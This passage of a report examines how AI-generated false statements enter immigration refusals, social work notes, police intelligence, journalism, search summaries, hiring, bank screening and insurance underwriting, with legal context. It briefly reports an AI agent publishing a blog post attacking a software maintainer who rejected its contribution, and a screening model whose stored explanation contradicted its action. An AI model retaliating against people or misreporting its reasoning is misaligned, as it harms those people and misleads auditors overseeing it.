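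Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) repeats much of the Star's report, including duties listed in the refusal letter, such as wiring control circuits, building robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. According to the Star, Adé had submitted no such duties. "I was disoriented how this could happen," she told the Star.

The letter also carried a disclaimer about generative AI, apparently the first in a Canadian immigration refusal. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the Star's description of the disclaimer, which stated that an officer had verified all generated content and that the department had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision.

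Adé found the error by reading the letter. Her lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. *When AI gets it wrong*, a newspaper column by the Canadian lawyer Deidre Powell (2026), describes the same sequence. Neither account gives a final decision on the application.

The Star's report supports two main facts, that the refusal rested on someone else's duties and that the letter disclosed the use of generative AI. Vukelic alleges that a model invented the duties. He said that "somehow, it hallucinated my client's job description", but he also said he would love to see what the officer saw.

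The text has other possible explanations. Moving2Canada (2026), a website for immigrants, interprets the case as the department using a different occupation code from the one Adé gave. Canada's official list of occupations describes typical duties under each code, so a wrong code, whether a person or a program chose it, could have introduced the duties of another trade. The text could also have come from another applicant's file.

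Later accounts state the allegation more firmly. Powell leaves open whether an officer, a tool or both caused the error, but New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that the Star found an AI-assisted review "fabricated details of her job duties". Claims can become more certain in retelling without a language model. Peoples Gazette's article contradicts itself about Adé, who is described as Nigerian in the headline and as a health scientist from France further down.

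The department told the Star that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister from two weeks before the refusal, states that the department doesn't allow generative AI to support decisions on applications. It also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses of the technology and describes a new internal chatbot for writing, summarising and analysis.

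These statements are consistent only if no officer relies on a generated summary when deciding. Adé's refusal depended on her job, so an officer who relied on a wrong summary of it could have reached the wrong decision without any recommendation from a machine. It is unknown whether this happened.

In April, a senator raised the reports of AI errors in immigration files (Senate of Canada, *Question Period*, 2026). Pierre Moreau, the government's representative, replied that AI was used to sort files and made no final decisions. When asked whether wrong sorting could keep a person from reviewing a file, he said that AI was "not triaging people". Neither answer explained where the robot panels had come from. The department's briefing, however, describes models that sort visa applications and automatically approve part of the simple ones.

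The disclaimer did not help Adé find out either. Either a model had generated the duties and the officer's verification had failed, or an officer had entered them by mistake and the verification did not cover them. The letter did not show which sentences were generated or which documents the officer had compared them with.

Officers may have little time for such comparisons. According to Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media, internal figures suggest that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. Adé had applied for permanent residence, so the figure may not apply to her case.

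### Social work notes in England and Scotland

AI transcription tools record a meeting and draft a case note from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied how social workers use them and published the results in February 2026 as *Scribe and Prejudice*. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law, the researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 councils between spring and autumn 2025. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described the findings in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Most interviewees were social workers, and the rest included council managers and experts from industry and universities.

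In Bruff's most serious example, the tool's note of a recorded conversation included symptoms of suicidal ideation, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned suicidal thoughts. The social worker checked the note and removed the passage before it reached the council's system.

This example also changed as others retold it. The Christian charity CARE (2026) wrote that erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation "have been reported in official records". That wording omits the fact that the social worker in the instance Bruff described had caught the error in time.

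The tools' designers rely on the social worker to review each note before it goes any further. Bruff reported that some interviewees read the draft for about two minutes, looking for glaring errors, then pasted it into the council's system. Others checked it line by line and saved no time. CASCAIDr mentions checks of up to an hour, and Imogen Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, writes in *Scribe and prejudice* that some people spent hours. Councils had not agreed on what an adequate check was.

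The social workers had a great advantage over the hiring manager who read Whitlock's file because they had been at the meeting. But memories fade, and they are little help in catching small errors. A worker would remember whether a client had mentioned suicide, but perhaps not the name of the client's former school.

None of the interviewees reported leaving such errors in their own notes, but some had seen them in colleagues' notes. The interviewees wouldn't know about errors they had missed, so this doesn't show that they were more careful than their colleagues. Bruff said it was hard to tell how often errors occurred, because most councils had evaluated the tools by how much time they saved.

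Other errors were less dramatic. The tools got names wrong, mistranscribed speech in some accents and dialects, and filled notes with pets and the weather when the important matter was that a child's parents were arguing. One social worker called the language a tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Such wording can affect how a reader sees a family even if every fact is right.

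The same interviewees were mostly enthusiastic about the tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and some worked normal hours for the first time in years. At the CELCIS webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, reported that a pilot had saved staff up to nine hours a week. Parker writes that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes at least as good as an overstretched social worker's. The interviews can't show whether this is true, because nobody compared either kind of note with recordings.

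Morgan's council requires its workers to edit every generated note and take responsibility for it. Managers then check, among other things, that the records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI had written them. The check is sensible, because a generic note is of little use to a child. But it also removes the kind of odd phrasing that alerted the lawyer in Victoria, so a later reader would need an explicit mark on the record to know that a model had drafted it.

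Just mentioning a check reassures people. Jed Meers of the University of York told the same webinar about an experiment in which carers in England read a description of a social care assessment. In one version, the social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool summarised the conversation, and only one of these mentioned that a social worker had checked the summary.

When no check was mentioned, the carers rated the process much worse on nearly every measure of fairness. When one was mentioned, they rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes on some measures, such as transparency, and lower on others, such as privacy. They knew that a check had taken place but not how long it took, so people could trust a record checked for two minutes as much as one checked for an hour.

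### A football match that never took place

The West Midlands Police case concerned fans of a football club rather than one person, but the false statement entered an official decision in the same way. In autumn 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham considered whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa in November. Police gave the advisory group an intelligence report that referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United.

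An officer used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, which produced a West Ham match that had never taken place. The statement therefore had no source, but the force put it in the report. The advisory group barred the visiting supporters. Neither the force nor the group had caught the error, although anyone could have looked up West Ham's past results.

The error surfaced when outsiders went through the police's reasons for the ban. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI and that the fixture had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct this, having learned that the source was Copilot. The Villa match had already taken place without the Maccabi supporters.

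The force had therefore lost track of where the sentence came from, and its chief constable gave Parliament a wrong account of its source. The explanation mattered because an ordinary search result leads to a page that someone can check, while a chatbot can generate a fixture that appears on no page.

HM Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined the case for the home secretary. In its January 2026 findings, the inspectorate listed the invented match among several inaccuracies and attributed the force's failings largely to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a view one already holds. Guildford retired within days.

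The inspectorate's findings make it unlikely that the invented match alone caused the ban. They also suggest another reason people fail to check generated statements. An officer who already thinks a group of fans is dangerous has little reason to question a statement that seems to fit that view.

### Invented quotations in Ars Technica

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a contribution from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote about this on his blog, and the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story. Its article contained quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written or said.

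One of the article's two reporters later explained publicly how this had happened. The reporter, who was ill at the time, had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. When the tool refused, the reporter pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases that looked like quotations. The reporter copied them into the article without checking them against the blog.

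Shambaugh noticed the false quotations because he read the article and knew what he had written. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and its editor-in-chief apologised and confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The site already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it was clearly labelled and served as a demonstration. The editor said a review of recent work had found no other cases.

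The site admitted that the quotations were false. The explanation of how they came about is the reporter's, although nobody seems to dispute it. A paraphrase can fairly represent what someone thinks, but readers take quotation marks to mean that these were the person's own words, so adding them made the text false even where the meaning was close. Any reader with the blog open could have found the error in seconds by searching for the quoted phrases.

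### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Canadian fiddler, after someone there saw a Google AI Overview that falsely called him a sex offender. AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above some search results. The software seems to have mixed up reports about MacIsaac with reports about another man with the same surname.

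The host read this statement on a results page and acted on it, so it did harm without anyone copying it into a file. No one at Google reviewed the summary before it appeared, so the host could check it only by opening the pages underneath and seeing whom they were about.

The error emerged when the host confronted MacIsaac. The First Nation apologised, and the summary later changed. Google responded in general terms that it uses such mistakes to improve its systems. The cancellation and its reason are well supported because the host acknowledged both.

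MacIsaac then filed a claim against Google. The claim's allegations about the company's responsibility and the damage to MacIsaac are one side's account, and whether a company is liable for such a summary is for the courts to decide. Gizmodo's and CKOM's reports describe how the episode came to light, but they can't show what the software did internally or how many people saw the same summary.

### The six cases side by side

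| Case | Statement | Check before anyone used it | Who noticed | What followed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | A doll used for sexual purposes was an age-appropriate toy | A manager's signature | The department's lawyer | New report to the court | Regulator's finding and worker's admission |
| Canada | A biomedical researcher wired control circuits | An officer's verification, according to the letter | The applicant | File reopened | Press reports; the role of AI is an allegation |
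| England and Scotland | A client had suicidal thoughts | The social worker's review | The same social worker | Passage removed from the draft | Research interview |
| West Midlands | Maccabi had played West Ham | Review by the force and the advisory group | Outsiders examining the ban | Correction to Parliament after the match | Inspectorate's findings and chief constable's admission |
| Ars Technica | Shambaugh had spoken certain sentences | Editing and a rule on AI text | Shambaugh | Article withdrawn, with an apology | Publisher's admission |
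| MacIsaac | A musician was a sex offender | None by a person | MacIsaac, once the host confronted him | Host's apology and a changed summary | Host's acknowledgement; claim against Google |

Only the social worker stopped the error before it reached anyone else. A case can show that a check failed, but usually not why. In experiments, people who see a machine's answer often go along with it. The manager in Victoria may have done the same, or may have read the report carelessly for some other reason, or hardly read it at all.

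The people who noticed the errors either already knew the facts or had a reason to be suspicious. Adé, Shambaugh and MacIsaac knew the facts about themselves, and the social worker had heard the conversation. The lawyer in Victoria noticed the strange wording, and the critics of the football ban were looking for weaknesses in the police's evidence.

Adé could object only because the department gave a reason. If the letter had said only that she didn't meet the requirements, she might have concluded that her research post didn't count. The immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari explains in New Canadian Media's article that the records applicants can request contain no simple note of whether automated sorting affected their file.

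### Why six cases give no error rate

An error rate needs a denominator, here the total number of generated statements in the files, and none of these cases supplies one. The number of cases that become known depends on three quantities:

known cases = generated statements in use × share that are false × share of false ones that come to light

Six known cases could come from 600 false statements if one in 100 comes to light, or from 60,000 if one in 10,000 does. Known cases may also rise because models are making more errors, because offices are using models more, or because people have become better at spotting the errors.

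Known cases also give a distorted picture of the errors, because glaring errors are more likely to come to light than subtle ones. A false statement that a biomedical researcher builds robot panels makes the news, but a doctorate date that is wrong by a year probably does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models write 1,000 glaring errors and 9,000 subtle ones, and that 10 per cent of the glaring errors but only 0.1 per cent of the subtle ones come to light. The public would hear of 100 glaring errors and nine subtle ones. Glaring errors would make up 92 per cent of the known cases but only 10 per cent of all errors.

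Errors that favour the person described are also likely to be under-reported. An applicant who reads that she led a team, when she was only a member, may say nothing. The error about the doll in the Victoria case is the only favourable one among the six cases, and neither the parents nor the child exposed it.

The British government's use of AI in asylum cases comes closer to providing a denominator. The campaign group Open Rights Group investigated it for six months and reported in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that the Home Office uses one tool to summarise claimants' cases and another to search for policy and country information. Claimants don't learn that AI has summarised their case. Home Office experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July.

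At that rate, experts would read about 30 of every 10,000 summaries. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of all summaries contained an error. About 500 of the 10,000 would then be faulty, and the experts would read one or two of those. A random sample of enough summaries can give a fair estimate of the error rate even if it is a small share of the total, but it does little to protect the claimants whose summaries no expert reads.

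Open Rights Group says these sample checks also found higher error rates than the Home Office's pilot did. A pilot may therefore understate the problem, perhaps because people take more care during a trial or because the cases are simpler. The group campaigns against such uses of AI, so there is more reason to be cautious about its interpretation than about the reported share of summaries checked.

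The human error rate also matters. Moving2Canada points out that simple administrative mistakes by officials also lead to wrong refusals, and social workers made errors in their notes long before they had transcription tools. To show that the tools made records worse, researchers would need to check random samples of generated and human-written notes from similar meetings against the recordings, counting omissions as well as errors.

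## Generated claims in hiring, background checks and underwriting

None of the six cases came from a personnel department, a bank or an insurer. All three now use software that scores people or writes about them, often before anyone on staff has spoken to them.

### What the software writes and who reads it

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spent ten months asking employers how they automate recruitment. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on more than 30 employers that volunteered. The report's *Key findings* chapter describes tools that scored CVs, written answers and interview transcripts. Some predicted candidates' personality types from their language and tone in video interviews. The tools commonly gave each candidate a score for "fit", which a hiring manager saw on a dashboard.

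Other hiring tools write descriptions of applicants. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes hiring systems in which a model summarises a résumé and recruiters or further models rely on the summary. In a research prototype described in *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025), one program scores the candidate, and three others, playing a chief executive, a technology chief and a personnel officer, discuss the scores and write feedback. The feedback could therefore mention weak leadership because of a low score rather than anything in the résumé. Some companies also sell employers reports on applicants' social media posts, and a paraphrase in such a report can leave out that a post was part of a joke or a quarrel.

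Besides checking customers against sanctions lists, banks search for bad news about them, which is called *adverse media screening*. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a program that takes the top ten search results for a name and has a model answer three questions about each page. The model then gives the person a risk score between 0 and 1 and writes a justification. The paper recommends keeping these justifications as "defensible evidence of due diligence", which would make the generated text a compliance record.

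Life insurers have begun to use models to summarise medical files. In November 2025, Aviva introduced a tool that condenses reports from applicants' family doctors, some of them more than 90 pages long (Aviva, 2025). Underwriters review the summary, then decide whether to offer cover and at what price. Aviva later extended the tool to critical illness cover and reported that it had roughly halved the time underwriters spent reviewing each case (Aviva, 2026).

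Vitality (2026) launched a similar process in April, starting with lower-risk applicants. In its pilot, the summaries were 81 per cent shorter than the reports, which would reduce 90 pages to about 17. Vitality lists "removing the need to manually review lengthy documents" among the benefits. Both insurers describe long periods of testing, but neither gives an error rate in its announcement.

### How common these tools are

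The ICO's evidence can't show what share of employers automate recruitment, because the employers volunteered. Some that it first approached had already stopped automating recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the ICO's report, quotes a survey from Zinc, which sells background checks. Of the 1,000 British personnel and recruitment staff surveyed, 37 per cent reported automating rejections entirely. An automated rejection may not involve a language model, since many employers filter out applicants with a yes-or-no question about their right to work.

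Wood's *AI in life and health* cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which 67 per cent of insurers had tested generative AI and 7 per cent had successfully scaled it. Aviva believed its summaries of GP reports were the first such product on the market, so the practice is probably about a year old in British life insurance. These figures don't measure how many decisions are based on a generated sentence.

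### One applicant on a dashboard

Suppose Whitlock now applies to a large hospital group that automates each stage of recruitment. Her file can lose information about its sources at every step.

| Material | What the software makes of it | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| CV and employer's letter | A short summary | Which document supports each sentence |
| Written answers | A fit score | The answers that raised or lowered it |
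| Video interview | A transcript, then notes | Her exact words and tone |
| Web and records search | A list of findings | The details that tie each finding to her and not to a namesake |
| All of the above | A colour on a dashboard | Every sentence behind the colour |

If the summary contains the false sentence about an investigation, and another model scores the summary, the error also affects the score. If a recruiter later deletes the sentence, the score stays the same unless somebody runs the scoring again. Whitlock could prove that "left after an investigation" is false, but a score of 4 out of 10 contains no statement for her to disprove.

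### Review that reaches only some applicants

Evidence seen by the ICO suggested that employers' software was in practice rejecting low-scoring candidates, because hiring managers seemed unlikely to look at those candidates' scores or answers. Most employers had told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and chose who went through.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them. A successful candidate at the same employer may have had a thorough human review.

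The number of applications helps explain this. One company in the report receives around 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Spending two minutes on each would take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour working days. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a typical process in which software scores or ranks the applications and the highest scorers may then meet a hiring manager.

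This kind of review tends to miss the errors that hurt candidates. False statements that flatter candidates tend to move them into the green group, where a manager reads each file and may notice the error, while damaging ones move them into the red group, where hardly anyone reads the files. Employers could then find that most of the errors they catch are flattering and conclude that the software is too generous.

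The ICO held voluntary conversations rather than carrying out an audit, so its findings can't show how many decisions were automated in this way. The findings also mostly concern scores, and employers may treat written summaries differently. Employers who expected to look bad were unlikely to volunteer, so the ICO's picture is more likely to be too favourable than too harsh.

### How accurate background checks were already

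Records about applicants were often wrong before anyone used a language model to write them. In *The problem with criminal records*, Lageson and Stewart (2024) compared official state records for 101 people with two commercial background checks on each person, one from a federally regulated company and one from an unregulated provider, such as a people-search website.

According to the abstract, reprinted in ACSOL's *The problem with criminal records* (2024), 60 per cent of participants had at least one false positive on the regulated check and 50 per cent on the unregulated check. A false positive was a charge the person did not have, according to Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*. About 90 per cent of participants had at least one false negative, a charge they did have that a check left out.

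These figures are shares of people, not of entries. If a report had ten entries and each had a 9 per cent chance of being false, about 61 per cent of reports would contain at least one false entry (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Comparing the 60 per cent with a model's error rate per claim would therefore make the model look far better than it is. At least about nine in ten participants must also have had a criminal record, because only someone with a real charge can have one missing. The rate of false entries could be very different among applicants without a record.

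In a statement quoted by HR Dive, Stewart attributed the errors partly to matching records by name and date of birth instead of by a unique identifier such as fingerprints. That can produce a *mixed file*, which combines records of two people. The Appeal lists this among background-check firms' frequent mistakes, along with reporting expunged records and failing to specify whether an arrest led to a conviction. The last omission makes a true statement damaging, because a reader may take the arrest as proof of guilt.

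If a report on an applicant contains an error, a language model can summarise the report faithfully and still state something false about the applicant. An accuracy test that only compares the summary with the report would miss the error.

### Attaching a record to the right person

Some companies now want models to match records to people. A shared name and date of birth is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), a collection of 100,000 invented people, contains seven pairs with the same name and birth date. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the population, so a database of 10 million people with equally common names would contain about 70,000 such pairs. The number in a real database could be quite different, because the software behind *ProfileFoundry* draws its names from limited lists.

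The collection's developers used it to build MatchDesk, which tests whether models recognise when they have too little information to identify someone. A model reads a customer's file and an alert, then declares a match, rules one out or passes the case to a person. When the evidence was complete, three models were right in 95 to 100 per cent of the main tests. The developers then gave the models 160 cases with too little evidence to decide, and 40 with enough evidence despite an incomplete history.

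| Result | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.3 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence: passed to a person | 92.5% | 98% | 61% |
| Too little evidence: declared a match | 7.5% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Enough evidence: passed to a person anyway | 80% | 37.5% | 0% |

Kimi never referred a case to a reviewer unnecessarily, but it attached the alert to the customer without good grounds in 61 of the 160 cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 12, and it also referred to a reviewer 32 of the 40 cases it could have decided. A bank that tested these models only on complete files would see almost no difference between them. The test is a small pilot, and newer versions of GPT and Kimi have since appeared.

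Mehmet Murat Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, ran a larger experiment in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026). Huyut tested three open models using 12,200 invented customers, some based on people on the British and EU sanctions lists. Ordinary software first raised alerts for similar names. The models then had to follow a written policy that let a bank dismiss an alert only if the date of birth or the name clearly belonged to somebody else.

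In the main test, the alerts concerned 1,653 innocent customers. A simple rule comparing birth dates sent 298 of them to an investigator, while the models sent between 7 and 206. The models spared more innocent customers an investigation because they could distinguish between similar surnames.

The models also dismissed alerts for 1.6 to 2.2 per cent of the listed people, while the rule dismissed none. Huyut's registered analysis had at first made the models look about as safe as the rule. A programming error had given 21 listed people birth dates that conflicted with the lists, so the rule's dismissals of them were counted as misses even though they followed the policy. Without those 21 people, none of the models met the safety margin Huyut had set in advance.

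One model sometimes dismissed an alert even though its written assessment supported escalating it. An auditor who read only the stored explanation would have misunderstood what the system did. Huyut concludes that banks should use these models only after a fixed date check and should escalate every case where a name is in doubt.

One matching mistake can also make others more likely. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) had models decide whether a new record belonged to a company whose profile already contained others. When the profile contained sixteen verified records, six open models accepted false matches with similarly named companies 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points more often, and two Claude models did so 24.0 and 22.0 points more often. One false merge made another from the same wrong company more likely. If the same happens with people, adding a single article about the other Carol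 Whitlock to a profile could make a model more likely to add other records about her. The experiment covered only companies, and the effect disappeared where a single record was enough to identify the company.

### A search for bad news that skips the hard cases

Chernakov and his co-authors tested their news-screening program on four groups. People under US sanctions received average risk scores of 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. Computer scientists with many publications, who served as the innocent group, averaged 0.015 to 0.029. Politicians and people on regulators' watchlists fell in between.

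The gap is large, but the innocent group was an easy test. A search for a prolific scientist mostly returns that scientist's own papers and staff pages, so few of the ten results are likely to be about a criminal with the same name. A search for a payroll clerk may return ten pages about the criminal and none about the clerk.

The program's identity question would not reliably separate them. The model has to rate its confidence that a page "describes a person named" Carol Whitlock, and a story about the other Carol Whitlock fits that description. A bank can add a date of birth or a known affiliation to the search, which would help when news stories mention one. According to the paper, the system may confuse people with common names, and a model may write plausible but false justifications. The paper gives no rate for either error.

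### Inventions and omissions in medical summaries

Researchers have studied medical summaries more closely than résumé summaries or news searches, and they find both invented facts and omissions. An invented illness may raise the price of an insurance policy or lead to a refusal, while an omitted illness may make the policy cheaper than it should be.

In Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries of real patients' notes. They complained of missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. Seventy-one comments were positive. The physicians commented on what they happened to notice, so these counts are not error rates.

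One of the five errors concerned the severity of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. According to the physician's comment, the cardiology note described it as severe and the summary described it as moderate. The paper's discussion reverses this, with moderate in the note and severe in the summary. The difference would matter a great deal to an insurer, and only checking the original note would show which account is correct.

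Two earlier studies that Kahl and colleagues cite also found omissions to be a serious problem. One, covering 450 clinical notes, found a hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent and an omission rate of 3.45 per cent. The other, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found that 47 of 100 summaries left out clinically relevant information, though it rated the potential for harm from individual errors as low on average.

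Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, compared AI summaries with human ones, which most of this research does not do. Seven GPs wrote 70 invented patient records, each covering ten consultations. GPT-4 and a GP who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words. Three other GPs then rated both summaries without being told who had written them, though they guessed correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

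The raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the doctors', so on short records a 2023 model was already about as accurate as a doctor. The AI was less likely to leave out something important but included more unnecessary information. Overall, the doctors' summaries scored slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00.

Length probably explains much of the difference from Kahl and colleagues' results. Their tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words), and 27 of the comments concerned limits of this kind. At 500 words a page, a 90-page GP report would be roughly 60,000 tokens, about seven times that tool's limit. Current models can process a whole report of that size, so omissions caused by lack of space should have largely disappeared. A model can still overlook a line in a long report, and results from 2023 models can't show how often current models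 do.

### One insurance file

Shemtob and colleagues' raters labelled only one invention a hallucination, but it would matter to an underwriter. The summary mentioned a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose well, and the next blood test had not yet taken place.

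Suppose Whitlock has diabetes, her doctor raises her dose for the same harmless reason, and she then applies for life insurance. The false reason could enter her file at two points.

The first is the doctor's own note, if an AI tool drafts it from a recording of the consultation. In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general reported on 20 such tools that the province had approved. JMIR reports that all 20 made at least one error in tests on simulated visits. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that nine of them fabricated clinical information, such as referrals and test orders. Will Falk, a health consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the auditor had examined tools from 2024 and that every serious user expects clinicians to review the notes. If Whitlock's doctor misses an error, the note enters the record under the doctor's name.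 The surgery's report to the insurer then includes the note among ordinary entries, probably with no sign that a model drafted it.

The second point is the insurer's own summary. Here the report is correct, but the model adds the false reason when condensing it. The underwriter could catch the error by opening the right page of the report, but an underwriter who reviews only the summary has no cause to look, because worsening diabetes is an ordinary thing to read about an applicant.

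Underwriters are badly placed to notice a model's errors. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* points out that clinicians who first meet a patient through a summary may struggle to tell rare but true details from a model's errors. Unlike a doctor, who can ask the patient, an underwriter usually works from the file alone, and Whitlock may see only a higher price.

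The same entry can matter again years later, when an insurer handling a claim checks for illnesses the customer did not disclose. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5882926*, a customer, Mrs H, took out life and critical illness cover in 2023 and claimed for breast cancer in 2024. Aviva declined the claim because she had not disclosed raised blood sugar, cancelled the critical illness cover and refunded the premiums. Nothing suggests AI was involved, but the case shows how much can depend on one line of medical history, even when the claim is for a different disease. If AI had made up that line while drafting a medical note, a customer who had answered every question truthfully would appear to have concealed an illness.

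Aviva's tool now also helps audit applications after customers submit them. An audit could expose an error in the first summary if it compared the application with the full medical report, but it would repeat the error if it relied on the same summary.

### The same facts with a different verdict

A summary can be accurate and still treat applicants unequally. Nghiem and colleagues wrote 1,073 artificial résumés and gave each one eight names associated with different combinations of race and gender. Four small or older models, including GPT-4o mini, produced nearly a million summaries. The first three sentences of each summary had to stick to the résumé, and the fourth explained how well the applicant suited the job.

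The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The fourth sentence usually didn't either, but it sometimes changed noticeably, especially with the three open models. For one chief executive's job, the version with an Asian woman's name included "the ability to direct staff", while the version with a Black man's name included "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". A fact-checker would not catch this difference because neither sentence is false.

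Two models then scored the applicants out of ten, using the résumé, the fourth sentence alone or the whole summary. The researchers counted how often two versions of the same applicant fell on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6. If *k* of the eight versions pass, *k*(8 − *k*) of the 28 possible pairs disagree, so three passes give 15 disagreeing pairs.

| What the scoring model read | Pairs that disagreed, GPT-4o mini | Pairs that disagreed, Gemma | Scores 2 or more points apart, GPT-4o mini | Scores 2 or more points apart, Gemma |
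|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.3% |

The last two columns give the share of applicants whose eight versions received scores at least two points apart. A model that read only the verdict was much less consistent than one that read the résumé. A model that read the whole summary was about as consistent overall as one that read the résumé. But where the fourth sentence had varied most, large score gaps were about twice as common with the whole summary as with the résumé, so the facts didn't fully cancel the effect of the verdict.

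When the models scored résumés directly, some groups of names consistently did better than others. With the fourth sentence alone, that pattern largely disappeared, and the remaining differences favoured no particular group. An employer that compared average scores by race would find little difference, even though applicants' names had still raised or lowered their individual scores.

Chance explains much of this. In 72 to 88 per cent of cases where changing the name made a large difference to the fourth sentence, running the model twice with the same name also produced a large difference. An employer could therefore find many of these cases by generating each summary twice and sending those that differ to a person. The experiment used invented résumés and no human recruiters, and the output of larger models may vary less.

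### Why a lost job or policy might never come to light

To show that someone lost a job or an insurance policy because of an invented sentence, an investigator needs to know what the sentence was, that it was false and that it affected the decision. Usually nobody knows all three. Whitlock knows there was no investigation but has never seen the sentence, which the employer has and believes. The software company may be able to tell how the sentence affected the score, but it has no reason to doubt the file.

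The ICO found that employers often gave candidates only general information about their recruitment tools, or a link to another company's privacy policy. Many employers didn't think they were making automated decisions, so they hadn't introduced the safeguards that the law requires for such decisions. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, but a candidate who is told so little may not suspect a problem, and so is unlikely to use them.

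Without logs, it may be impossible to reconstruct a decision even after someone complains. In Victoria, the department could not recover what its worker had typed into ChatGPT. A hiring tool that writes a new summary whenever a document arrives could overwrite the version the manager read.

Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet, and public reports don't always supply the missing details. The ICO named no employers or tools, and it described no harm to candidates because its work did not cover outcomes. Aviva and Vitality report time saved but do not trace any individual decision to a sentence in a summary. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that such losses are rare.

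The closest example of such a loss is MacIsaac's cancelled concert, and he learned the reason only because the host told him. Mrs H could complain because her insurer told her which illness it thought she had concealed. A rejected applicant whose email gives no reason has no specific claim to dispute.

Lageson and Stewart found errors in commercial background checks by obtaining the reports and comparing them with official records. They also interviewed the people concerned. Researchers could check generated summaries the same way if employers and insurers released them to applicants. A lawsuit against the hiring-software company Eightfold concerns whether applicants in the United States have a right to see such material.

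## What courts and regulators have required

Anyone who holds a record containing a false claim about a person may have to check the claim, show it to that person, correct it or pay for the harm. These duties depend on the country and on who holds the record. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that supply reports on people to employers, insurers and lenders. European data protection law covers almost any organisation that keeps information about people. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation.

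### Reports that companies sell about people

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. Its sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described a company with files on 45 million people (Kistler and Bhaumik, *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, 2026). The files covered people's drinking, marriages and morals, and much of the information came from neighbours. A Senate report warned that a person rejected because of such a file had "no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him".

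The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies to *consumer reports* from *consumer reporting agencies*. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to third parties, usually for a fee. A consumer report is any communication from an agency about a person's credit, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that someone uses, or expects to use, in deciding on credit, insurance or a job. The definition does not distinguish between reports written by people and reports written by programs. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), courts have long applied the Act to reports containing opinions and interviews, and sometimes to predictions.

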